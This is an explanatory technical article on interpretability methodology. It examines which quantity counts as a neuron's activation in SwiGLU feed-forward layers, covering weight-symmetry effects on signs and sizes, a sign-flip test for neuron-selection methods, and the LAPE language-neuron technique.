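# Defining a neuron's activation in SwiGLU feed-forward layers

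## What a SwiGLU neuron computes and which numbers can be read from it

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something back. Attention layers carry information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often by looking for single neurons that respond to a particular language, concept or fact. They usually run the model on a lot of text, record a number called the activation for each neuron at each token, and keep the neurons whose activations stand out.

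In older models, there was little choice about which number to record as a neuron's activation. Most current open models, including the LLaMA family, use SwiGLU feed-forward layers, in which each neuron computes two values from the same input and multiplies them. Each neuron therefore produces several numbers, and more than one of them could reasonably be called its activation.

### The older layer and the key-value memory view

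A neuron in the older layer has one input vector and one output vector. It takes the dot product of the layer's input $x$ with its input vector and applies a non-linear function $f$. It then multiplies its output vector by the result and adds the product to the residual stream. The classic choice for $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

The most influential interpretation of this layer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the input vector of neuron $i$ its key, $k_i$, and the output vector its value, $v_i$. Leaving out bias terms, the layer is then

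$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

and the scalar $m_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$ is the memory coefficient. The layer works like a soft lookup: the input matches some keys better than others, and the output is a sum of the values, each weighted by its match. A textbook neural memory does the same with a softmax, which forces the weights to add up to one. The feed-forward layer skips that normalisation.

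To find out what keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 text prefixes that gave each neuron its highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as prefixes ending in the same word, and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the actual next token of the key's best prefix. It did about 3.5% of the time in the upper layers and almost never in the lower ones. The upper-layer rate is far above chance (0.0004%), but most values can't be interpreted this way.

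In this picture, $m_i$ measures how well the input matches the key, determines whether the neuron is active, and weights the value. Geva and colleagues count a memory as active when its coefficient is above zero, which is true of between 10% and 50% of each layer's 4,096 memories for a typical input. With ReLU, $m_i$ is never negative, so a neuron either adds a positive multiple of its value or adds nothing. A researcher could use "activation" for any of these three quantities without causing confusion, because they were all the same number.

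### What SwiGLU changes

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the layer with a product of two projections of the same input, only one of which goes through a non-linear function. With the function SiLU in that place the layer is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. There are now three weight matrices instead of two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer, so that every variant had the same number of parameters. After full pre-training the SwiGLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text (lower is better), against 1.677 for ReLU and 1.683 for SiLU without a second branch. A variant with no non-linear function at all, just the product of two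 linear projections, came in at 1.648. So most of the gain in this experiment seems to come from the multiplication and not from the particular gate, though each figure rests on a single full-length run.

The paper jokingly credits the design's success to "divine benevolence" and offers no theory of why it works, so anyone interpreting the layer has no original account of what each branch is for. Sebastian Raschka, in an explainer on the layer, describes the names "gate" and "up" as implementation conventions. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use a similar layer, GEGLU, which has GELU in place of SiLU.

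It helps to look at one neuron at a time, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, do in presenting their tool for browsing the neurons of gated models. A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector and an up vector on the input side and one output vector. It adds to the residual stream the vector

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\cdot\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,\cdot\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, a normalised copy of the residual stream. A study can record any of the following as the neuron's activation:

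- the gate pre-activation, $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$;
- the gate output, $s = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)$;
- the up value, $u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$, which passes through no non-linear function;
- the product, $a = s\,u$, the number that multiplies the output vector;
- the size of the contribution, where the contribution is the vector $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ and its size is the absolute value of $a$ times the length of $w_{\text{out}}$;
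- an attribution score, which estimates how much the model's final output depends on the neuron. One common method, integrated gradients, raises a chosen value from zero to its actual level and sums the gradient of the output along the way.

The first five depend only on the layer's input and weights. The attribution score also depends on which output we choose to explain, such as the probability of the correct next token, and which value we choose to raise.

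### The shape of SiLU

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU for agents that play Tetris and Atari games. Other papers call the same function Swish. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The curve is close to zero for large negative inputs, with a value of about −0.0005 at $z = -10$ and about −0.03 at $z = -5$. As $z$ increases, the curve falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near $z = -1.28$, then rises through zero at $z = 0$. For larger positive inputs, the output approaches the input itself, with values of 0.73 at $z = 1$, 1.76 at $z = 2$ and 4.97 at $z = 5$. Elfwing and colleagues describe the function as an "undershooting" version of ReLU.

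$s$ is positive exactly when $g$ is, but their averages can have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron has $g = -10$ on nine tokens and $g = 2$ on the tenth. Its mean gate pre-activation is −8.8, and its mean gate output is about +0.18. A study that averages over a corpus before comparing neurons could therefore rank this neuron near the bottom or well up the list, depending on whether it averages $g$ or $s$. When $g$ is negative, $s$ also loses information, because the SiLU curve falls and then rises, so $g = -1$ and $g = -1.6$ both give about −0.27.

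The undershoot matters little in a plain SiLU layer, because the coefficient never falls below −0.28. But SwiGLU multiplies the gate output by $u$, which has no bound in either direction, so a small negative $s$ and a large negative $u$ can make a large positive product.

### Three neurons

Take three neurons in the same layer, on the same token. The numbers are invented, but each case can occur in a real model.

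| Neuron | $g$ | $s$ | $u$ | $a$ | Gate positive? | Up positive? | Product positive? | Rank by size of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.76 | 0.1 | 0.18 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.31 | −4 | −1.24 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| C | −1 | −0.27 | −5 | 1.34 | no | no | yes | 1 |

Suppose a researcher calls a neuron active when its value is above zero. The active neurons are A and B if that value is the gate, A and C if it is the product, and only A if it is the up value. All three rules are natural translations of the ReLU criterion, and in a ReLU layer they would be the same rule.

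Rankings disagree even more sharply. Ranking by gate output gives the order A, B, C, and ranking by the absolute value of the product gives the reverse. Neuron A has by far the largest gate output, but its product is close to zero because its up value is. Neuron C has the largest product, although it counts as closed under a gate criterion. Ranking by the signed product puts B last, even though B changes the residual stream about seven times as much as A does if their output vectors are equally long. The sign of $a$ records only whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, and B subtracts, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

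The proviso about length matters in practice because the size of a neuron's contribution depends on the length of its output vector as well as on $a$, and a ranking by $a$ alone leaves that length out. If the output vector of A has length 10 and the other two have length 1, the contributions have sizes 1.76 (A), 1.24 (B) and 1.34 (C), and A comes first again.

### One quantity, many names

Recording one of these quantities requires finding it in code, where the names of the matrices vary. Libraries in the LLaMA tradition call the three weight matrices gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj. PyTorch's *FeedForward* documentation, for a layer derived from Llama 2, describes gate_proj as the projection that goes through the activation function and up_proj as the one that multiplies the result. Numbered names are also common. For Llama 3.1 8B, kshirol-dev's *Ch 5 — The Feed-Forward Network* matches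 gate_proj to w1, up_proj to w3 and down_proj to w2. Both input matrices have shape 14,336 by 4,096, so each layer has 14,336 neurons, and neuron $i$ corresponds to row $i$ of gate_proj, row $i$ of up_proj and column $i$ of down_proj. W2 was already the output matrix in the two-matrix layer, which is probably why the added matrix is called W3.

Researchers often read intermediate values through TransformerLens, a software library that exposes them at named points called hooks. In its `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp` module, `hook_pre` is the output of the gate projection, `hook_pre_linear` is the output of the other input projection, and `hook_post` is the input to the output matrix. None of the three gives $s$ directly. Gerstner and Schütze, who mostly follow the same terminology, add the label "swish" for $s$. The three hooks fire only in the library's compatibility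 mode with processed weights; outside it, only the hooks on the layer's input and output work.

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses another vocabulary, which is tidier than most because it has a separate name for each of the vectors $s$, $u$ and $a$.

| Quantity | Where it arises | Numbered weights | Shazeer | TransformerLens | Szatkowski and colleagues |
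|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$, gate pre-activation | output of gate_proj | W1 | $xW$ | hook_pre | no separate name |
| $s$, gate output | SiLU of the output of gate_proj | W1, then SiLU | Swish of $xW$ | no hook | gate |
| $u$, up value | output of up_proj | W3 | $xV$ | hook_pre_linear | up-projection |
| $a$, product | input to down_proj | input to W2 | input to $W_2$ | hook_post | intermediate |
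| output vector | column of down_proj | W2 | row of $W_2$ | weight, not a hook | part of the down-projection |

(Whether a neuron owns a row or a column depends only on whether the paper writes vectors to the left or to the right of its matrices.)

The table covers the common conventions, but papers depart from them freely. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) numbers the matrices in order, so its second matrix is up_proj, whereas Llama's w2 is down_proj. Szatkowski and colleagues write g for the gate vector after the non-linear function, which is $s$ here. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* calls the linear branch the "value branch", though in the key-value memory view the value is the output vector. Gerstner and Schütze use $W_{\text{in}}$ in the older layer for the only input matrix, which feeds the ReLU, and in the gated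 layer for the linear branch. Both uses are reasonable, but anyone who ports an analysis from an old model to a new one by looking up "in" will switch from the activated branch to the linear one.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) writes the product as $W_G\,x$ times the Swish of $W_K\,x$. Its "gating matrix" $W_G$ is the linear branch, up_proj, and the K labels the SiLU branch as the key, which needs separate justification. A reader who takes "gating matrix" to mean gate_proj will swap the two branches. The swap changes the result because only one branch passes through SiLU. For neuron B, it turns a product of −1.24 into one of −0.04. The paper's measurements do not depend on the label, because Ye and colleagues record the product and count a neuron as active when the product is positive.

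The other case is harder to resolve. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that lead a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It counts active neurons in LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 models, which all have gated layers, but its formula has only two matrices. The formula applies an activation function to the output of $W_{\text{up}}$, then applies $W_{\text{down}}$. The paper gives SwiGLU as an example of the activation function and counts a neuron as active when the function's output is above zero. If $W_{\text{up}}$ stands for the branch that actually passes through SiLU, the criterion is a positive gate, and it selects A and B. If "SwiGLU" stands for the whole gated product, it selects A and C. If the notation is taken literally and SiLU is applied to the output of up_proj, it selects A alone. On one set of algebra questions, the paper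 reports about 820,000 active neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA with ordinary prompts and 790,000 with step-by-step prompts, but the formula alone does not determine which of the three sets of neurons shrank.

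## Which signs and sizes carry meaning

Neuron B in the example above had a product of −1.24, so a rule that selects positive products skipped it. But the minus sign depends on how the model stores the neuron's weights. Negating two of B's weight vectors would turn −1.24 into +1.24 without changing any of the model's outputs. Only some readings stay the same under edits like this, so checking whether a reading does is a simple way to test what it can mean.

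### Two edits that leave the layer's function unchanged

Both edits preserve the neuron's contribution, $s\,u\,w_{\text{out}} = a\,w_{\text{out}}$. The first edit reverses the signs of the up vector and the output vector. The up value becomes $(-w_{\text{up}})\cdot x=-u$ and the product becomes $-a$. The contribution is still $(-a)(-w_{\text{out}})=a\,w_{\text{out}}$. This holds for every input, so the edit changes nothing later in the model. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) state this symmetry in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

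The second edit multiplies the up vector by any $c>0$ and divides the output vector by $c$. This changes $u$ to $cu$ and $a$ to $ca$ but leaves the contribution unchanged, since $(ca)(w_{\text{out}}/c)=a\,w_{\text{out}}$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives this result for individual neurons. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states it for a whole layer, with any invertible diagonal matrix on the up side and its inverse on the output side. The matrix's diagonal entries can be negative, so this version covers both edits at once, with a separate factor for each neuron.

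Neither edit touches the gate vector, so $g$ and $s$ stay the same on every token.

The signs and ranking of the three neurons' products can change while the model computes the same function. With the original weights, A and C have positive products. If B and C are flipped, A and B have positive products instead. If only C is flipped, only A has a positive product. Multiplying A's up vector by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 raises its product from 0.18 to 1.76 and moves A from last to first in the ranking by absolute product.

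### Why the gate is different

The same trick fails on the gate. Write $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)$. Then

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(cz)=c\,z\,\sigma(cz)\qquad\text{but}\qquad c\,\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=c\,z\,\sigma(z)$$

and the two agree only when $c=1$ or $z=0$. With $c=2$, they are 1.76 and 1.46 at $z=1$, and −0.24 and −0.54 at $z=-1$. The mismatch varies from token to token, so no fixed change to the other two vectors can cancel it. Flipping the gate vector fails too, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(-z)=\mathrm{SiLU}(z)-z$. A gate output of 1.76 at $z=2$ would become −0.24.

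The length of the gate vector therefore affects what the neuron computes. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes SiLU as the $\beta=1$ member of the family $\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z)=z\,\sigma(\beta z)$. For large $\beta$ the curve is close to ReLU, and at $\beta=0$ it is the straight line $z/2$. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{Swish}_c(z)$, making the gate vector $c$ times as long makes the gate $c$ times as sharp. A neuron whose $g$ stays near zero multiplies two nearly linear projections, while one whose $g$ swings between −20 and 20 has a gate close to ReLU.

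So the size of $g$ gives the token's position on the SiLU curve, which means the same thing for every neuron. This is less true of neurons with very sharp gates, because SiLU scales almost like ReLU far from zero. At $z=10$ and $c=2$, both sides of the comparison above are 20.00 to two decimals. If nearly all of a neuron's gate pre-activations are that large, positive or negative, the size of $s$ is almost as arbitrary as the size of $u$, and only the sign of $g$ is firmly fixed.

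A negative $g$ can also carry information. In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a small class of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. These neurons separate similar inputs by mapping them to very different negative values, especially in early layers. The inputs often involve syntactic tokens.

### What each reading can support, and how to repair it

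The two symmetries are published results. The entries in this table follow from them by algebra.

| Reading | Is its sign meaningful? | Is its size comparable across neurons? | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$, gate pre-activation | yes | yes, as a position on the SiLU curve | no repair needed |
| $s$, gate output | yes, same sign as $g$ | yes, but it doesn't measure effect | to compare effects, use the contribution |
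| $u$, up value | no | no | sign: a convention or a target direction; size: multiply by the length of the output vector |
| $a$, product | no | no | the same two repairs |
| size of the contribution | it has no sign | yes, within a layer | for a direction, add a target |
| attribution score (value times gradient, starting from zero) | yes, relative to the output it explains | yes | no repair needed |

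Rescaling the activation $a$ doesn't change the attribution score, which is the product of $a$ and its gradient. If $a$ becomes $ca$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is divided by $c$, so the product stays the same even though the gradient alone changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* similarly notes that the raw gradients of the up and output weight vectors scale in opposite directions under the second edit.

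Comparisons within one neuron mostly remain valid, since each edit multiplies the neuron's product by the same factor on every token. If the product is three times as large on one token as on another, or has opposite signs on the two, that remains true after the edit. Dividing $a$ by its standard deviation over a corpus removes $c$ except for its sign. A correlation between $a$ and a label, such as whether the token is French, keeps its size but can change sign, so neurons should be selected by absolute correlation.

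**Size.** Multiplying $|a|$ by the length of the neuron's output vector gives the size of its contribution, which can be compared across neurons. Rescaling the weights without changing the layer's output can make $a$ larger, but it shortens the output vector by the same factor, so the size of the contribution stays the same. The comparison works best within a layer, because later layers read a normalised copy of the residual stream, and a contribution of a given size has less effect where the stream's norm is larger.

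The objection that real models don't have randomly rescaled neurons has some merit. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) trained small SwiGLU models with the second edit, rescaling, imposed on them. In a 48-layer model, ordinary training ended with perplexity 34.78 points higher than a corrected method, which came close to the 28.48 of the model without rescaling. The gap is large, though each setting was run only once. Rescaling preserves the function a model computes but changes how the model trains, so the lengths in a trained model are not arbitrary draws.

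Even so, $|a|$ works as a measure of effect only if all output vectors in a layer are about equally long, and nothing evident in training would make them so. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, instead favours neurons whose up and output vectors have the same length, because this minimises the sum $\|c\,w_{\text{up}}\|^2+\|w_{\text{out}}/c\|^2$ for a fixed function. Two such neurons can still have output vectors of very different lengths.

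**Sign by convention.** A study can also fix the free sign with a stated rule. Gerstner and Schütze needed such a rule to sort neurons in OLMo-7B, an open SwiGLU model, into those that predict a set of tokens and those that suppress it. The output vector alone doesn't determine which a neuron does, because a negative product reverses its effect. They used the sign of the cosine between the gate and up vectors. When the cosine is positive, $g$ and $u$ tend to share a sign, so the product tends to be positive. In effect, the rule orients each neuron so that its gate and up vectors point the same way.

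Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope tool preprocesses the weights before it records activations. Its published values fit the same rule. Neuron 31.9634 (layer 31, neuron 9,634) has opposed gate and up vectors in the 2025 paper but aligned ones in GLUScope, where the signs of its activations are reversed.

The rule is reproducible, which is the main requirement for a convention, but the sign it assigns often depends on a very small cosine. Across the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the absolute cosine between gate and up vectors is mostly near zero. They warn that the cosine is not a very trustworthy guide to the typical sign of the activation, but their counts of 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons in OLMo-7B depend on it.

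Another possible convention is to run the model on a reference corpus and choose signs so that each neuron's product with the largest absolute value is positive. Gerstner and Schütze describe six OLMo-7B neurons in detail, with extremes from 20 million tokens of text. In five of the six, the largest activation of one sign is more than twice the size of the largest of the other sign, for example 18.63 against −3.66. The two conventions agree on four neurons. They disagree on neuron 31.9634 and on neuron 29.4180, whose gate and up vectors have a cosine of only −0.03. All six are late-layer neurons chosen because they looked interpretable, so the corpus rule may be less clear-cut for other neurons. Its results also depend on the corpus.

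The same problem affects analyses that use only weights. The flip reverses the sign of the gate vector's cosine with each of the other two vectors, but preserves the cosine between the up and output vectors. Gerstner and Schütze therefore plot the two gate cosines as absolute values and interpret only the sign of the up-output cosine. A positive sign means the neuron writes roughly the direction its up vector detects, and a negative sign means it writes the opposite.

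**Sign relative to a target.** When a study has a particular output in mind, it doesn't need a convention. Let $t$ be a token's unembedding, the vector that the model compares with the final residual stream to compute that token's score. Then

$$a\,(w_{\text{out}}\cdot t)$$

is positive when the neuron pushes directly towards the token and negative when it pushes away. Both edits cancel inside this expression, so it repairs size and sign together. It ignores the final normalisation and anything that later layers do with the contribution, which makes it most useful near the end of the model. The same formula works for any other direction of interest, such as one that separates two languages.

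OLMo neuron 30.10972 shows why the sign of an activation should be read together with the output vector. The neuron's strongest activation in the 20-million-token sample is −6.14, and its output vector points away from the unembedding of "when". Multiplying the two gives a push towards "when", so the negative sign doesn't mean that the context inhibits the neuron. If the linear input and output vectors were both flipped, the activation would be +6.14 and the output vector would point towards "when". The target formula gives the same positive number in both cases.

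### The flip test

The first symmetry gives a test that anyone can run on a definition of activation before arguing about what it means:

1. Select neurons with the definition in question and save the list.
2. Choose a random half of the neurons in every layer. For each chosen neuron $i$, negate row $i$ of up_proj and column $i$ of down_proj.
3. Confirm that the model's outputs haven't changed. Negation is exact in floating-point arithmetic, so any difference beyond ordinary run-to-run noise points to a bug.
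4. Repeat the selection with the same code on the same text, and compare the two lists.

If the lists differ, the selection depends on a sign that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Multiplying each up vector by a random power of two and dividing the matching output vector by the same number tests whether the selection also depends on size. Powers of two avoid rounding differences as long as no value becomes too large or too small for the number format.

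Selections based on $g$ or $s$ stay the same under both the sign flip and the rescaling. A selection based on the absolute product also survives the flip, but rescaling generally changes it unless the product is multiplied by the length of the output vector. The flip changes the result of any rule that counts positive values of $u$ or $a$. For example, a neuron whose product was positive on 3% of tokens now has a positive product on about 97%. This also changes scores built on firing rates, such as LAPE, which measures how unevenly a neuron fires across languages.

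The flip test needs the model to stay the same, so both vectors have to flip together. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) reversed only the output vectors in models they had trained, to study how a neuron's input and output sides fit together. This intervention changed the models, and their outputs shifted towards common tokens.

The objection that real models don't come with random edits is weaker for signs than for sizes. Initial weights usually come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so each neuron was equally likely to start with its two vectors flipped. Flipping them also flips their gradients, and a standard optimiser such as Adam then makes the mirrored update at every step. The same training procedure was therefore just as likely to produce the flipped version of the trained model. A selection that fails the test would have picked different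 neurons if only the random signs at initialisation had been different.

Passing is a low bar, of course. Ranking by gate output passes, and it still puts neuron A first.

### GeGLU, ReLU gates and bilinear layers

How much the signs and sizes of the weights can change without affecting the layer's output depends on the gate's activation function. Gerstner and Schütze state the sign flip for gated neurons in general. The other entries below follow from the formulas.

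| Layer | Product | Which vectors can flip together? | Which vectors can exchange scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| older ReLU layer | $\mathrm{ReLU}(k\cdot x)$ | none | input and output |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | up and output | up and output |
| GeGLU | $\mathrm{GELU}(g)\,u$ | up and output | up and output |
| ReLU-gated layer | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\,u$ | up and output | all three |
| bilinear layer | $g\,u$ | any two of the three | all three |

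The whole table of readings also applies to Gemma models, which use GeGLU, because GeGLU behaves almost the same way as SwiGLU here. GELU multiplies its input by $\Phi(z)$, the cumulative normal distribution, where SiLU multiplies it by $\sigma(z)$. Scaling $z$ by $c$ changes $\Phi(z)$, just as it changes $\sigma(z)$.

With a ReLU gate, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $c$, so multiplying the gate vector by $c$ and dividing the up or output vector by $c$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The sizes of $g$ and $s$ are therefore not comparable across neurons, and only the sign of $g$ keeps its meaning. Raw coefficients in the older ReLU layer are not comparable across neurons for the same reason. Geva and colleagues ranked text prefixes within each neuron and counted coefficients above zero, which avoids the problem because rescaling changes neither the ranking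 nor the count.

Bilinear layers drop the non-linear function altogether. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, write each neuron's product as

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^{\top}(w\,v^{\top})\,x$$

and point out that only the symmetric part of the matrix $w\,v^{\top}$ affects the result, because the same $x$ stands on both sides. That part is $\tfrac12(w\,v^{\top}+v\,w^{\top})$, which stays the same when $w$ and $v$ trade places. Gate and up are interchangeable, so the question of which branch is the "real" activation has no answer in a bilinear layer.

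Pearce and colleagues first pick an output direction, then sum the matrices of all neurons, weighted by how much each neuron writes in that direction, and split the result into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector $e$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ adds $\lambda(e\cdot x)^2$ to the output in that direction. The sign of $e$ is arbitrary, but it disappears in the square, so there is no need to choose one. The sign of $\lambda$ shows whether the term pushes towards the chosen direction or away from it. Stating a product's sign relative to a target resolves the ambiguity in the same way.

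SwiGLU differs from the bilinear case by the factor $\sigma(g)$, since $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u=g\,u\,\sigma(g)$. Only this factor distinguishes the gate from the up branch. It is always positive, so the sign of the product is the sign of $g$ times the sign of $u$. Near $g=0$ it is about one half, so the neuron is almost bilinear.

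## Reading the gate: when a neuron fires

The two edits that preserve a SwiGLU layer's function leave the gate vector unchanged, so the share of tokens on which a neuron's gate is open doesn't depend on which equivalent set of weights the model uses. This measure is best known for its use in finding language neurons, whose gates are often open on text in one language and rarely open on text in others.

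Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Their formula for LLaMA's layers separates the gate and up branches, and they count a neuron as active when its gate output $s$ exceeds zero, regardless of its up value. Since $s$ always has the same sign as $g$, the output of gate_proj, a program can check the sign of $g$ instead.

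### How LAPE selects neurons

1. Run the model on text in each language separately. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language, in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
2. For each neuron and each language $k$, compute the activation probability $p_k$, the share of tokens with $s>0$.
3. Divide each $p_k$ by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the results $p'_k$ add up to one.
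4. Compute the entropy of these shares, $\mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k$.
5. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.
6. Drop any neuron whose activation probability doesn't exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model, which is 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B. A neuron that passes counts as specific to every language in which it exceeds the threshold.

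With seven languages, the entropy ranges from 0, when the gate opens in only one language, to $\ln 7=1.95$ nats, when it opens equally often in all of them. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.)

The filter in step 6 is necessary because step 3 discards the absolute rates. A gate that is open on 60% of French tokens and 5% of the rest has the same entropy as one that is open on 0.12% of French tokens and 0.01% of the rest, even though the second gate rarely opens. Reimplementations of LAPE should probably apply the filter before the ranking. Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, which is already 1% of its 2.29 million neurons, so a filter applied after the ranking could have removed very few.

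If the threshold, the 95th percentile, is 0.515, then the gate is closed on about half of the tokens or more for nearly all neurons and languages.

### What the selected neurons do

To test the selection, Tang and colleagues set the activations of each language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of newer Wikipedia text per language. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had switched off. This happened in LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which have gated layers, and also in models such as BLOOM, whose older layer design has no separate gate. In BLOOM, the value that LAPE counts also multiplies the output vector, so the formula measures something different than in LLaMA.

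LLaMA-2 70B also answered open-ended questions in each language, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the grades with different neurons switched off. Its last column shows the lowest grade after switching off another language's neurons.

| Language of the question | Neurons found | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
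| Chinese | 5,153 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 6,082 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Switching off a language's own neurons damages answers in that language most, and switching off random neurons has little effect, so LAPE does find neurons that matter more to a particular language. But the separation between languages is much weaker here than in the perplexity results. Switching off the Spanish neurons damages French answers almost as much as switching off the French ones.

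Overlap between the lists explains part of this. The counts for the six languages and English add up to about 34,500, so the selected neurons have an average of one and a half language labels each, and roughly a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same. LAPE does little to prevent this overlap. A gate that is open on 60% of both French and Spanish tokens and 5% of the rest has an entropy of 1.31, barely above the 1.23 of a gate that is open on 60% of French tokens and 5% of the rest. Overlap between related languages can't fully explain the result, though, because switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish grade from 3.51 to 2.49.

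LAPE selects only 836 neurons for English. Tang and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2 needs fewer neurons for English because English dominates its training data. I would put less weight on the number, since LAPE measures how exclusive a neuron is to a language. A neuron whose gate is open on 90% of English tokens and 50% of tokens in every other language has an entropy of 1.92, close to the maximum, so LAPE does not select it even if the model relies on it heavily for English.

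The selected neurons cluster at the two ends of the model. The second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues think the early layers translate text into a shared representation and the last layers turn that representation back into words of a particular language.

They also tried a variant of LAPE that uses each neuron's mean activation value instead of its activation probability. In LLaMA-2 7B this variant separated languages less well. For example, switching off the neurons it identified as Indonesian also hurt performance in Spanish. A few very large values can dominate a mean. A mean gate output can also be negative, in which case the normalised values are no longer probabilities and their entropy is undefined. The comparison favours counting how often a neuron fires over averaging its values,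 but both versions use the gate output, so it doesn't show whether the gate is a better choice than the product.

The ablations don't settle that choice either. Setting $s$ to zero also sets the product $a=s\,u$ to zero, which removes the neuron's whole contribution, including whatever the up value added. The same ablation could test neurons selected by any other reading.

### Two neurons that gates and products rank differently

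Two invented neurons, with the same seven languages, illustrate how much the choice matters for LAPE. Neuron D's gate is open on 60% of French tokens and 5% of other tokens, and its up value is positive or negative at random. Neuron E has a positive product on 95% of French tokens and 10% of other tokens.

| Neuron and count | French | Each other language | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, open gates | 60% | 5% | 1.23 |
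| D, positive products | 50% | 50% | 1.95 |
| E, positive products | 95% | 10% | 1.36 |
| E, positive products after the sign flip | 5% | 90% | 1.83 |

For D, the gate rates add up to $0.60+6\times0.05=0.90$, so French has a share of $0.667$ and each other language has $0.056$. The entropy is

$$-0.667\ln 0.667-6\times0.056\ln 0.056\approx 0.27+0.96=1.23.$$

If we count positive products instead, the pattern disappears. When D's gate is open, the product is positive half the time. When the gate is closed, $s$ is slightly negative, so the product is positive whenever the up value is negative, which is also half the time. These closed-gate products can be tiny, but each counts as much as a product of 5. At $g=-10$ and $u=-1$, for example, the product is only about 0.0005. D therefore scores the maximum entropy, and LAPE never selects it.

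Neuron E looks like a reasonable French neuron, with an entropy of 1.36. After the sign flip, its rates become 5% in French and 90% in the other languages, its entropy rises to 1.83, and it drops far down the ranking. If it still made the list, its label would be wrong, because its rate exceeds a threshold near one half in every language except French.

A short formula covers the cases in between. Let $q$ be the probability that the gate is open in some language and $r$ the probability that the up value is positive, and suppose the two are independent within that language. Then

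$$P(a>0)=q\,r+(1-q)(1-r)=(1-r)+(2r-1)\,q.$$

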